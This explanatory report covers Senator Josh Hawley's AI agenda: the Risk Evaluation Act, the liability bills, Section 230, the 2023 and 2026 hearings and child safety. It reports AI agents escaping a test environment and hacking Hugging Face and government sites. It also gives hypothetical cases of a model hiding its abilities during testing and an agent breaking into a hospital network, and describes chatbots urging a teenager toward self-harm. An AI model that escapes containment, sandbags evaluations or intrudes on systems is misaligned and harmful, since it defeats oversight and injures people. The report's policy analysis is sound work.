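# Senator Josh Hawley's AI agenda: liability, child safety, workers and China

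## Hawley's argument, the 2023 hearings and the plan for federal testing

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is one of the members of Congress most active on artificial intelligence. Before he entered the Senate in January 2019, he was Missouri's attorney general and opened an investigation of Google. Since 2023 he has introduced a series of AI bills, usually with a Democratic partner. The bills would have the federal government test the most capable models, let people sue the companies behind AI products, punish companies whose chatbots harm minors, require employers to report layoffs caused by AI, keep data centers from raising household electricity bills, and cut American AI development off from China.

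Much of Hawley's influence comes from subcommittees, small panels of senators that hold hearings on particular subjects. In 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the Senate, he was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Its chairman, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, became his most frequent partner on AI. When Republicans took the majority in January 2025, Hawley became chairman of the Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. He also chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Although AI is outside those subjects, he used that subcommittee on September 30, 2026 for a hearing on AI agents (systems that take actions on computers) that had hacked outside organizations. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*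 (2026) describes the hearing. Democrats take control of the House and Senate on January 3, 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), so Hawley will soon lose both chairs.

A Senate bill can fail at several stages. It first goes to a committee, where most bills end because the committee never votes on them. If the committee approves a bill, the majority leader decides whether it gets time on the floor, where 60 of the 100 senators must usually agree to end debate before a simple majority can pass it. The Senate can also pass a bill more quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single senator's objection blocks this. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that an objection of this kind stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat,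 in the fall of 2026. A bill that passes the Senate still needs the approval of the House and the president. Any bill left unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

Section 230 comes up in nearly everything Hawley proposes. This part of a 1996 law generally shields online services from liability for content that others supply. If a Facebook user posts a damaging lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but usually not Facebook. It is unclear whether the immunity covers chatbots. The company's model composes the answer, which suggests that the company is the author, but the model also draws on other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt. In June 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would settle the question against the companies by removing the immunity for generative AI.

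### Self-government and work

Hawley gave his fullest account of the reasons for his AI agenda in a speech on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist wing of the American right. He told the story of Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who searches for a plant that will defeat death and loses it to a serpent, and drew from it the lesson that human beings have limits and that their dignity is tied to those limits. He contrasted this view with transhumanism, the belief that technology should carry people beyond the body and its mortality. He traced transhumanism to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings." Citing the words "a few," Hawley argued that an attempt to overcome ordinary human limits will always belong to an elite and has no place for farmers or construction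 workers, who make their living with their bodies.

He then made an argument about power that does not depend on his claims about transhumanism. He said smartphones and social media had moved power from users to companies, and that AI would extend the transfer from people's attention to their livelihoods. A man with no work to do cannot support a family or provide for his own future, and so, Hawley said, he is not free. Freedom here means independence from other people's will, an old idea in republican political thought, and most people secure it through a job. This argument is stronger than the one about transhumanism, which relies on the motives of technologists who, Hawley said, "quietly believe" it. Those motives are hard to check. He also made the bold prediction that self-driving vehicles would put truckers and delivery drivers out of work "near instantly."

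The proposals in the speech anticipate most of his later legislation. He wanted most jobs reserved for humans, and said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He called for property rights in personal data, full repeal of Section 230, age checks on chatbots, and government inspection of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. He also wanted companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He defended states' freedom to regulate AI while Congress delays. The Senate had removed a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill that summer.

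By June 2026 Hawley's tone had changed somewhat. In his keynote for American Compass, a conservative think tank concerned with labor and industry, he spoke of a national covenant and told Republicans that they could be "the party of the boardroom" or the party of the worker, the family and the small town. He also said, in excerpts his office published as *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), that AI left to itself would gather power into very few hands. Five days later The Free Press, an online magazine, published his essay *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). It begins in Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000 whose council approved a $6 billion data center despite residents' doubts. Within weeks, voters had removed every council member up for reelection. Hawley called AI a tool that people can use for good or ill, and he rejected a universal basic income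 on the ground that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem. On jobs, though, he asked only that the government study the labor market and commit resources to helping workers adapt, and he did not mention banning self-driving vehicles.

Hawley appeals to self-government in all three texts. "A country governed by experts is not a republic," he wrote in the essay. That principle rules out leaving AI to the companies, but it does not settle which public body should take charge. Since 2023, Hawley has backed the courts, a regulatory agency and Congress itself for that role.

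### Three hearings in 2023

The Blumenthal–Hawley subcommittee opened its AI hearings on May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Hawley asked in his opening remarks whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or the atomic bomb.

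Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the license. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses, rather than the technology as a whole.

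Hawley doubted the agency because, he told the witnesses, agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, a failure that political scientists call capture. He asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Congress could create a private right of action, which lets individuals sue under a statute, and anyone harmed by the technology could bring evidence into court. When Altman asked whether people could already sue, Hawley answered that no federal law guaranteed that right for harm from generative AI. Altman agreed that clearer laws would be a good thing. Marcus objected that lawsuits would enrich lawyers and move too slowly, since litigation can take a decade. Hawley asked whether they would be slower than Congress. He thought the threat of a suit alone would change how companies behaved.

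Each man was partly right. A lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff and a defendant who can pay. A family whose child was harmed by a chatbot can bring such a case, and the prospect of a jury may well make a company more careful. Lawsuits are poorly suited to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, because the loss could exceed everything the company owns and nobody wants to wait for the attack to happen. Some check before release is hard to replace for harms of that kind.

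The July 25 hearing concerned those harms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that within two or three years AI might supply the steps most people are missing to make biological weapons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged public research into countermeasures. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and he asked Amodei about the supply of chips and how a Chinese attack on Taiwan would affect it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a mandatory shutdown of any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. By the fall of 2026, as Roll Call reported, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked government websites and outside firms.

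On September 12 the subcommittee heard Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith supported licensing and "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Hartzog warned that transparency rules and ethics principles are half measures if lawmakers stop there. Hawley pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13 to 18. Smith pointed to the chatbot's uses in schoolwork and did not promise to raise the age.

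### The framework of September 2023

By then Hawley and Blumenthal had published a short, five-part framework for legislation that included both of the approaches argued over in May.

Its first part was a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register. To hold a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would track AI's effects on employment. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules, which reflected Hawley's worry about regulatory capture.

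The legal accountability part would let both the oversight body and private citizens sue companies when AI systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognized harms. Congress would also make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. The national security part called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency part would require developers to disclose information about training data, accuracy and limitations. Users would be told when they were dealing with an AI system, and the public would get a database of incidents. The last part, on consumers and children, would give people notice and a human review when AI makes consequential decisions about them, more control over their personal data, and strict limits on generative AI aimed at children.

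The outline had no legal force and left open the hardest details, such as what requirements a model must meet to be licensed. Hawley has since split its proposals into separate bills. The version that grew out of the licensing proposal is considerably milder than the original.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), 25 days after the speech about Gilgamesh. In the announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley argued that testing would better inform Congress and the public about the risks. The bill would mainly produce information. The Energy Department would measure the risks and Congress would decide what to do about the results, which fits Hawley's distrust of government by experts.

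The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commerce, including anyone who has taken the first steps toward a training run. Each developer must take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program and must give the energy secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. That may include the system's code, training data, details of its architecture and its weights (the numbers set during training, which are in effect the model itself).

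The program would test for "adverse AI incidents." The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which means deceiving the people in charge by, for example, hiding capabilities. It also covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets, which reflects Hawley's own concerns. Some definitions are very loose. For example, a system meets one of the criteria for loss of control if it merely operates outside its intended scope. This looseness does little damage in a program that collects data, but it would be a serious defect in a rule that decided which models could be sold.

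Testers would have to try at least the tricks that real attackers use to get past a model's safeguards. Each developer would receive a formal report. No one could release a covered system, or give outsiders access to it, without first meeting the duties to participate and to hand over information. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

The bill penalizes a company for refusing a test but not for failing one. Suppose company A trains a model with 1 trillion parameters (adjustable values) on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26, enough for the bill to cover the model. The Energy Department requests the weights, A supplies them, and the testers discover that the model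 conceals its abilities when it detects a test. They report this, and the department uses the report in its advice to Congress. A can still release the model, because no provision makes release depend on the result. If A instead refuses to hand over the weights, it may not release the model, and after 60 days it owes at least $60 million, even if the model has never been used outside the company.

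Company B trains a model half the size on the same text. That takes 6 × 10^25 operations, so the bill does not apply, however capable the model is.

Company B is exempt because the bill measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Hawley and Blumenthal partly anticipated this by letting the energy secretary propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which amounts to passing a second law. Relying on a fixed computation threshold is a serious flaw in a bill about the most advanced systems, and a threshold based on measured capability would serve the bill's purpose better.

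The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which leaves about nine months of testing to base the plan on. In the plan, the department would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, suggest ways to monitor computing hardware and cloud services, and say whether the work needs a new agency or more money. It would also have to assess whether AI might approach superintelligence, roughly a system that matches or exceeds people in most domains and could alter itself to escape their control. The program would have to consider nationalization as one option for handling that prospect. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

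### Delay, capture and the choice of the Energy Department

The libertarian magazine Reason was the quickest to attack the bill. Its article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* says "testing and approval before deployment" would slow American companies in the global AI race. It quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." The word "approval" overstates what the bill requires, as the case of company A shows. But Ball has a point, and the bill's drafting strengthens it. The bill never defines what it means to participate, sets no deadline for the department to finish a test, and gives the developer no appeal. A company that has waited four months for its turn could not be sure whether it was free to release its model, and an energy secretary who wanted to stall the release could exploit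 that doubt. A fixed time limit on testing would remove most of this objection.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) reached a similar verdict for different reasons. The bill grants no formal regulatory authority, but compulsory disclosure backed by fines makes it regulation in practice. The reviewer was certain that active regulation would follow. Hawley and Blumenthal would probably not dispute that prediction, since the bill orders a plan for such regulation.

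Defenders of mandatory testing reply that the alternative is to trust the companies. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. The coalition called for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards in the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). S.2938 lacks binding safety standards, so by the coalition's measure the bill would be a beginning at best.

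Hawley raised the problem of regulatory capture in 2023, but his bill only partly addresses it. The bill provides for outside assessments and blind evaluations "to the extent feasible," and its yearly reports to Congress would let legislators notice if the program became lax. However, it drops the 2023 framework's conflict-of-interest rules and the independence of the oversight body. A cabinet secretary would run the program for the president. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Donald Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax that September. Under a president with that view, the program could weaken even without industry influence.

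The case for having the Energy Department run the tests is that it looks after the nuclear stockpile and so has people and machines for secret technical work. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, an earlier U.S. Senate bill, made this case in its findings, citing 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and classified computing that already serves the weapons program. Those resources are a real advantage for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. It is much less obvious what nuclear laboratories know about labor markets or civil liberties, which Hawley's bill also assigns to them.

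Funding is the larger difficulty. The 2024 bill, which died, would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years for research and infrastructure as well as risk evaluation, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. S.2938 provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News pointed out, so the laboratories would have to take staff and computing time from other work within 90 days.

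### The request for a vote

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. Neither sponsor leads that committee. A year later, after AI agents had broken into outside systems and AI company employees had publicly voiced fears about their own products, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued in the letter, which Solender reported on September 15, 2026. Blumenthal repeated the request at Hawley's hearing on September 30.

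The timing was poor because House leaders had ruled out action on AI before a recess that ran past the November election, and separate bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). S.2938 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before January 3, 2027.

Other bills now go further than S.2938. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious proposals for frontier AI as of December 4, and Hawley's was not among them. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, which S.2938 would not. One, Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which is close to the licensing Hawley endorsed in 2023. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, is a House draft whose only Republican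 backer is Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senate Democrats, who will control the schedule from January, were still debating in late November how to move quickly on AI, and one had proposed a select committee for the purpose (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

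## Letting people sue AI companies

Hawley prefers lawsuits to regulators partly because he distrusts agencies, but there is also an economic argument for lawsuits. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. But if other people would bear the loss, the company saves money by going without it. A company that must compensate its victims has a reason to buy the safeguard, even if no regulator ever thought of it. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, make this case in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a one-page summary of their bill. The bill relies on the threat of damages rather than prescribing steps that developers must take.

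The incentive weakens if the company cannot pay full damages. A company worth $100 million can lose no more than that, so the same safeguard saves it only $1 million in expected damages and is no longer worth the price. The incentive disappears if courts will not hear victims' claims. Since 2023, Hawley has sponsored four bills that would let victims bring those claims to court.

### Removing the Section 230 defense

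Hawley and Blumenthal's June 2023 bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would prevent an online service from invoking Section 230 against a civil claim or criminal charge if the conduct at issue involved its use or provision of generative AI. The bill would not create a new right to sue. If a chatbot falsely told a user that a local dentist had a fraud conviction, the dentist would sue under state defamation law, which would determine what the dentist had to prove and what damages were available. The company could still argue that it had not been careless, but it could not use Section 230 to end the case at the start.

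AI companies probably do not have immunity under Section 230 now, because the law does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating the content. When the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text written by AI falls outside the immunity, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. A company could argue that a chatbot summarizing a web page is like a search engine showing an extract, which courts have protected.

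The bill's wording is too broad. If a user writes a defamatory post and the platform's AI tool only corrects the spelling, the conduct arguably "involves" generative AI, and the platform could lose its immunity for that post. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

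### Personal data and copyrighted works

The second bill grew out of a hearing that Hawley's crime subcommittee held on July 16, 2025, about AI companies' use of pirated books to train their models. Hawley called the companies' conduct "the largest intellectual property theft in American history." The novelist David Baldacci testified about the use of his work. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, urged Congress to let the courts finish ruling on fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted material without permission.

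In early rulings in June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco found that training AI on books was fair use in the cases before them. One of them, William Alsup, also found that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled that case for $1.5 billion.

Five days after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) summarizes its terms. Individuals could sue any person or company that used, sold or exploited their personal data or copyrighted works without clear, affirmative consent. Training a model on the material would be grounds to sue, even if the model never reproduced it. Plaintiffs could join a class action and, if they won, obtain financial penalties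 and an injunction.

Because liability would depend on consent, a company might lose a case under this bill that it would win under fair use. That would help writers, but getting consent from everyone whose words appear in a large training set is close to impossible. The rule would favor companies that can pay for licenses from big publishers. Plaintiffs would also struggle to prove that a company had used their work. When a company asks for consent, the bill requires it to name the third parties that will receive the person's data, but this does not help people who were never asked. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and the tracking page *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (wtfvote.us, 2025) lists no later action.

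### AI as a product

Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would apply product liability to AI systems. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compared AI systems to a toy car, saying that parents can sue the maker if the car breaks and injures a child. Product liability developed around physical goods, however, and courts have often hesitated to extend it to software.

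Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue in federal court. They could seek compensation, injunctions and legal fees, and the U.S. attorney general could also seek civil penalties. The harms covered include physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

The bill offers four routes to winning against a developer, and a claimant needs only one:

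- **Defective design.** The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system. The claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- **Failure to warn.** The developer knew of a risk, or should have foreseen it, and gave inadequate warnings or instructions. Obvious risks need no warning, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a minor.
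- **Express warranty.** The developer made a specific promise about the system, the system did not live up to it, and harm followed.
- **Unreasonably dangerous defect.** The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Here the developer is strictly liable, which means that it must pay even if it took all possible care.

The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors." Without that language, a company might argue that it never designed the behavior that caused the harm, because developers do not write most of a model's behavior by hand. The bill also lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects.

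A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it and causes harm. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is present and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then try to recover the money from the developer. Neither company can use its terms of service to waive the user's rights under the bill.

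The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. That matters to Hawley, who has defended state AI laws against his own party's leaders. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Leake Andersson, traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for the states. The bill is therefore less hostile to business than its critics suggest. Manufacturers have long favored making plaintiffs prove that a better design was available.

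The bill's failure to mention Section 230 could undo much of this work, because a chatbot company could still try to use that law as a defense against the new federal claim. Congress would need to add the central provision of Hawley's 2023 bill to rule out that defense.

### What the courts have decided

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. After her 14-year-old son died, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app that offers AI companions (chatbots designed to simulate personal relationships). The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

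The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and Garcia still had to prove the defect and the cause of her son's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow the decision, but they don't have to.

Two days before Conway ruled, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or damages. Together, the rulings suggest that a plaintiff has a better chance challenging how a company built its chatbot than challenging a particular false sentence.

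### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hawley opened an investigation on September 9. In a letter to Altman, he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken stronger action after its researchers noticed the problem, and he complained that the company had redacted important details from its public report. He asked 16 questions and set an October 1 deadline for answers, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and whether it answered Hawley's questions is not public.

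Altman also declined to attend the hearing on September 30. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company looked forward to working with Hawley on legislation. Hawley described his view of the law as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The legal difficulty is intent, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter computers without permission. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the breach, the result would read like a criminal indictment. But Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity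 unit, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not look to a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim surprise and that after several incidents the companies know what their agents can do.

Kajunju shows that companies know of a risk, but they can know of it without knowing that an agent is breaking into a particular computer. Prosecutors would probably need a law that punishes recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk.

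Ohm wanted Congress to reduce the role of intent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death. He saw a role for existing law too, including state tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices.

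Other witnesses concentrated on preventing attacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, wanted companies to give independent researchers employee-level access while developing their models and to keep readable records of the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted companies to give outsiders access to incident logs and disclose how much computing power they devote to safety research. These proposals would also help plaintiffs, because a lawsuit over an agent's behavior is hard to win without a record of what the agent did.

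### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley said it targets reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. The bill would amend the hacking law. A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), outlines its main terms.

A deployer, which the bill calls an operator, would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against it. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute developers and deployers for hacking offenses, including attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

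The developer standard, as 葉 describes it, is harsher than Hawley's word "reckless" implies, because a person who should have known about a danger may only have been careless. Carelessness is usually enough for damages but rarely for prison, and courts tend to read criminal statutes as requiring more. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping "should have known" for civil suits and requiring actual recklessness for criminal charges.

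### An agent in the emergency room

At the hearing Hawley gave the example of an agent that crashes an emergency room. Suppose a billing company licenses an agent from a large American developer and tells it to resolve disputed invoices. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to look for records, and the emergency room's computers fail for six hours. An ambulance carrying a stroke patient has to go to another hospital, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

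Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient would sue the developer. Her lawyers could argue that the developer could have built the agent to stop at any system it had no permission to enter. If they could not identify the exact flaw, they could ask the court to infer one, because a billing agent without a flaw does not ordinarily break into hospital systems. Medical experts would then have to show that the stroke would not have caused the same damage without the delay. If the patient won, the developer would owe her compensation. The court would dismiss the billing company from the case because it used the agent as intended.

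The hospital might have no claim, because the clause that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Elsewhere, the bill has a section on harm to a "business or consumer" and defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, and replacing "individual" with "person" would fix it.

If the developer never sold the agent and it escaped during an internal test, the patient's lawyers would have to persuade a court to read the AI LEAD Act more broadly than it is written. Under the bill, courts would judge a defect as of the time of "sale or distribution," and here there was neither. The bill is therefore poorly suited to the kind of accident that led to Hawley's investigation.

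The Murphy bill would fill that gap because its reported terms do not depend on a sale. A prosecutor would ask whether the developer had reasonable safeguards and whether it should have known that its agent could hack. After the incidents of 2026, a large developer could hardly deny that it should have known, so the case would be about the safeguards. The billing company would probably escape liability unless it knew of the danger and ignored it.

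The hospital would also have a better chance of compensation. The hacking law already lets anyone who suffers a loss sue the violator when the violation impairs medical care, but the same provision bars suits over the negligent design of software. Unless Hawley and Murphy remove or override that exclusion, a developer could use it to defeat the hospital's claim.

### Objections to the bills

Free speech is a serious objection to some of these claims. A company that can owe damages because a chatbot's words distressed someone may make the chatbot avoid medicine, politics and other subjects on which people need frank answers. According to its findings, the AI LEAD Act works "without implicating expressive speech," but its list of harms includes emotional distress and damage to reputation, which words alone can cause. Conway's distinction in *Garcia* partly answers this objection, because a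 court can examine whether an app checked users' ages or kept children online too long without judging the opinions it expressed. The objection has little force against the hospital's claim, since breaking into a computer is conduct rather than speech.

Small developers have more reason to worry about the AI LEAD Act than about Hawley's testing bill, which applies only to models trained with enormous amounts of computation. The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold, and its definition of AI covers almost any software that makes recommendations. A two-person company could face the same claims as OpenAI but have far less money for lawyers.

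Liability is harder to assign for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model and the agent harms another company. The AI LEAD Act seems to protect the original developer from liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Everyone who releases an open model can anticipate that some users will remove its safeguards, so the protection could fail in the most common case. Supporters can reply that developers should consider foreseeable dangers before release. That is a fair reply for a model capable of serious cyberattacks but a poor one for a small translation model, and the bill should distinguish between them.

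*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes one way to do so. It compares ordinary liability with immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclosure, and with funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. A compensation fund would also help where the main obstacle is proving causation, because victims would not have to reconstruct how a system failed when its records belong to the defendant. But the fund may do little to encourage caution unless riskier companies pay more into it.

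Opponents can also argue that existing law is enough. Reason noted in October 2025 that *Garcia* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, a similar suit over a teenager's death, might clarify whether AI companies owe users a duty of care. Ohm praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for its ability to adapt. In one test of that ability, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer-access law. The group filed the suit the day before Hawley's hearing and is seeking an order against further unauthorized access, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

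*Garcia* settled before any higher court could set a precedent, which shows the drawback of waiting for the courts. The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents at all. Relying on lawsuits works only if the law gives victims a claim. The AI LEAD Act would mostly make existing principles more certain for ordinary product injuries, but new legislation matters much more for an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

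In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee and, like the testing bill, will lapse on January 3 if Congress does not pass it. Durbin, its lead sponsor, is retiring from the Senate that day, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner to revive it.

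## Chatbots and children

Hawley wants Congress to act on companion chatbots before children are harmed, since a lawsuit can help a family only afterward. His GUARD Act would keep minors off these chatbots and fine companies whose products draw children into sex or self-harm. The bill has advanced further in the Senate than his testing and liability bills.

### Meta's guidelines and the parents' testimony

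On August 14, 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document whose rules allowed the company's chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were errors that conflicted with its policies, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta's reply does not show how often its chatbots talked to children that way. Hawley opened an investigation on August 15 and asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force.

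On September 16 Hawley's crime subcommittee heard from three parents and two experts, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Hawley had invited Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who did not come or send anyone. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe alleges that Character.AI's chatbots sexualized her autistic teenage son, encouraged him to injure himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment center when she testified. Doe also says that the company forced her lawsuit into private arbitration, citing terms that capped its liability at $100.

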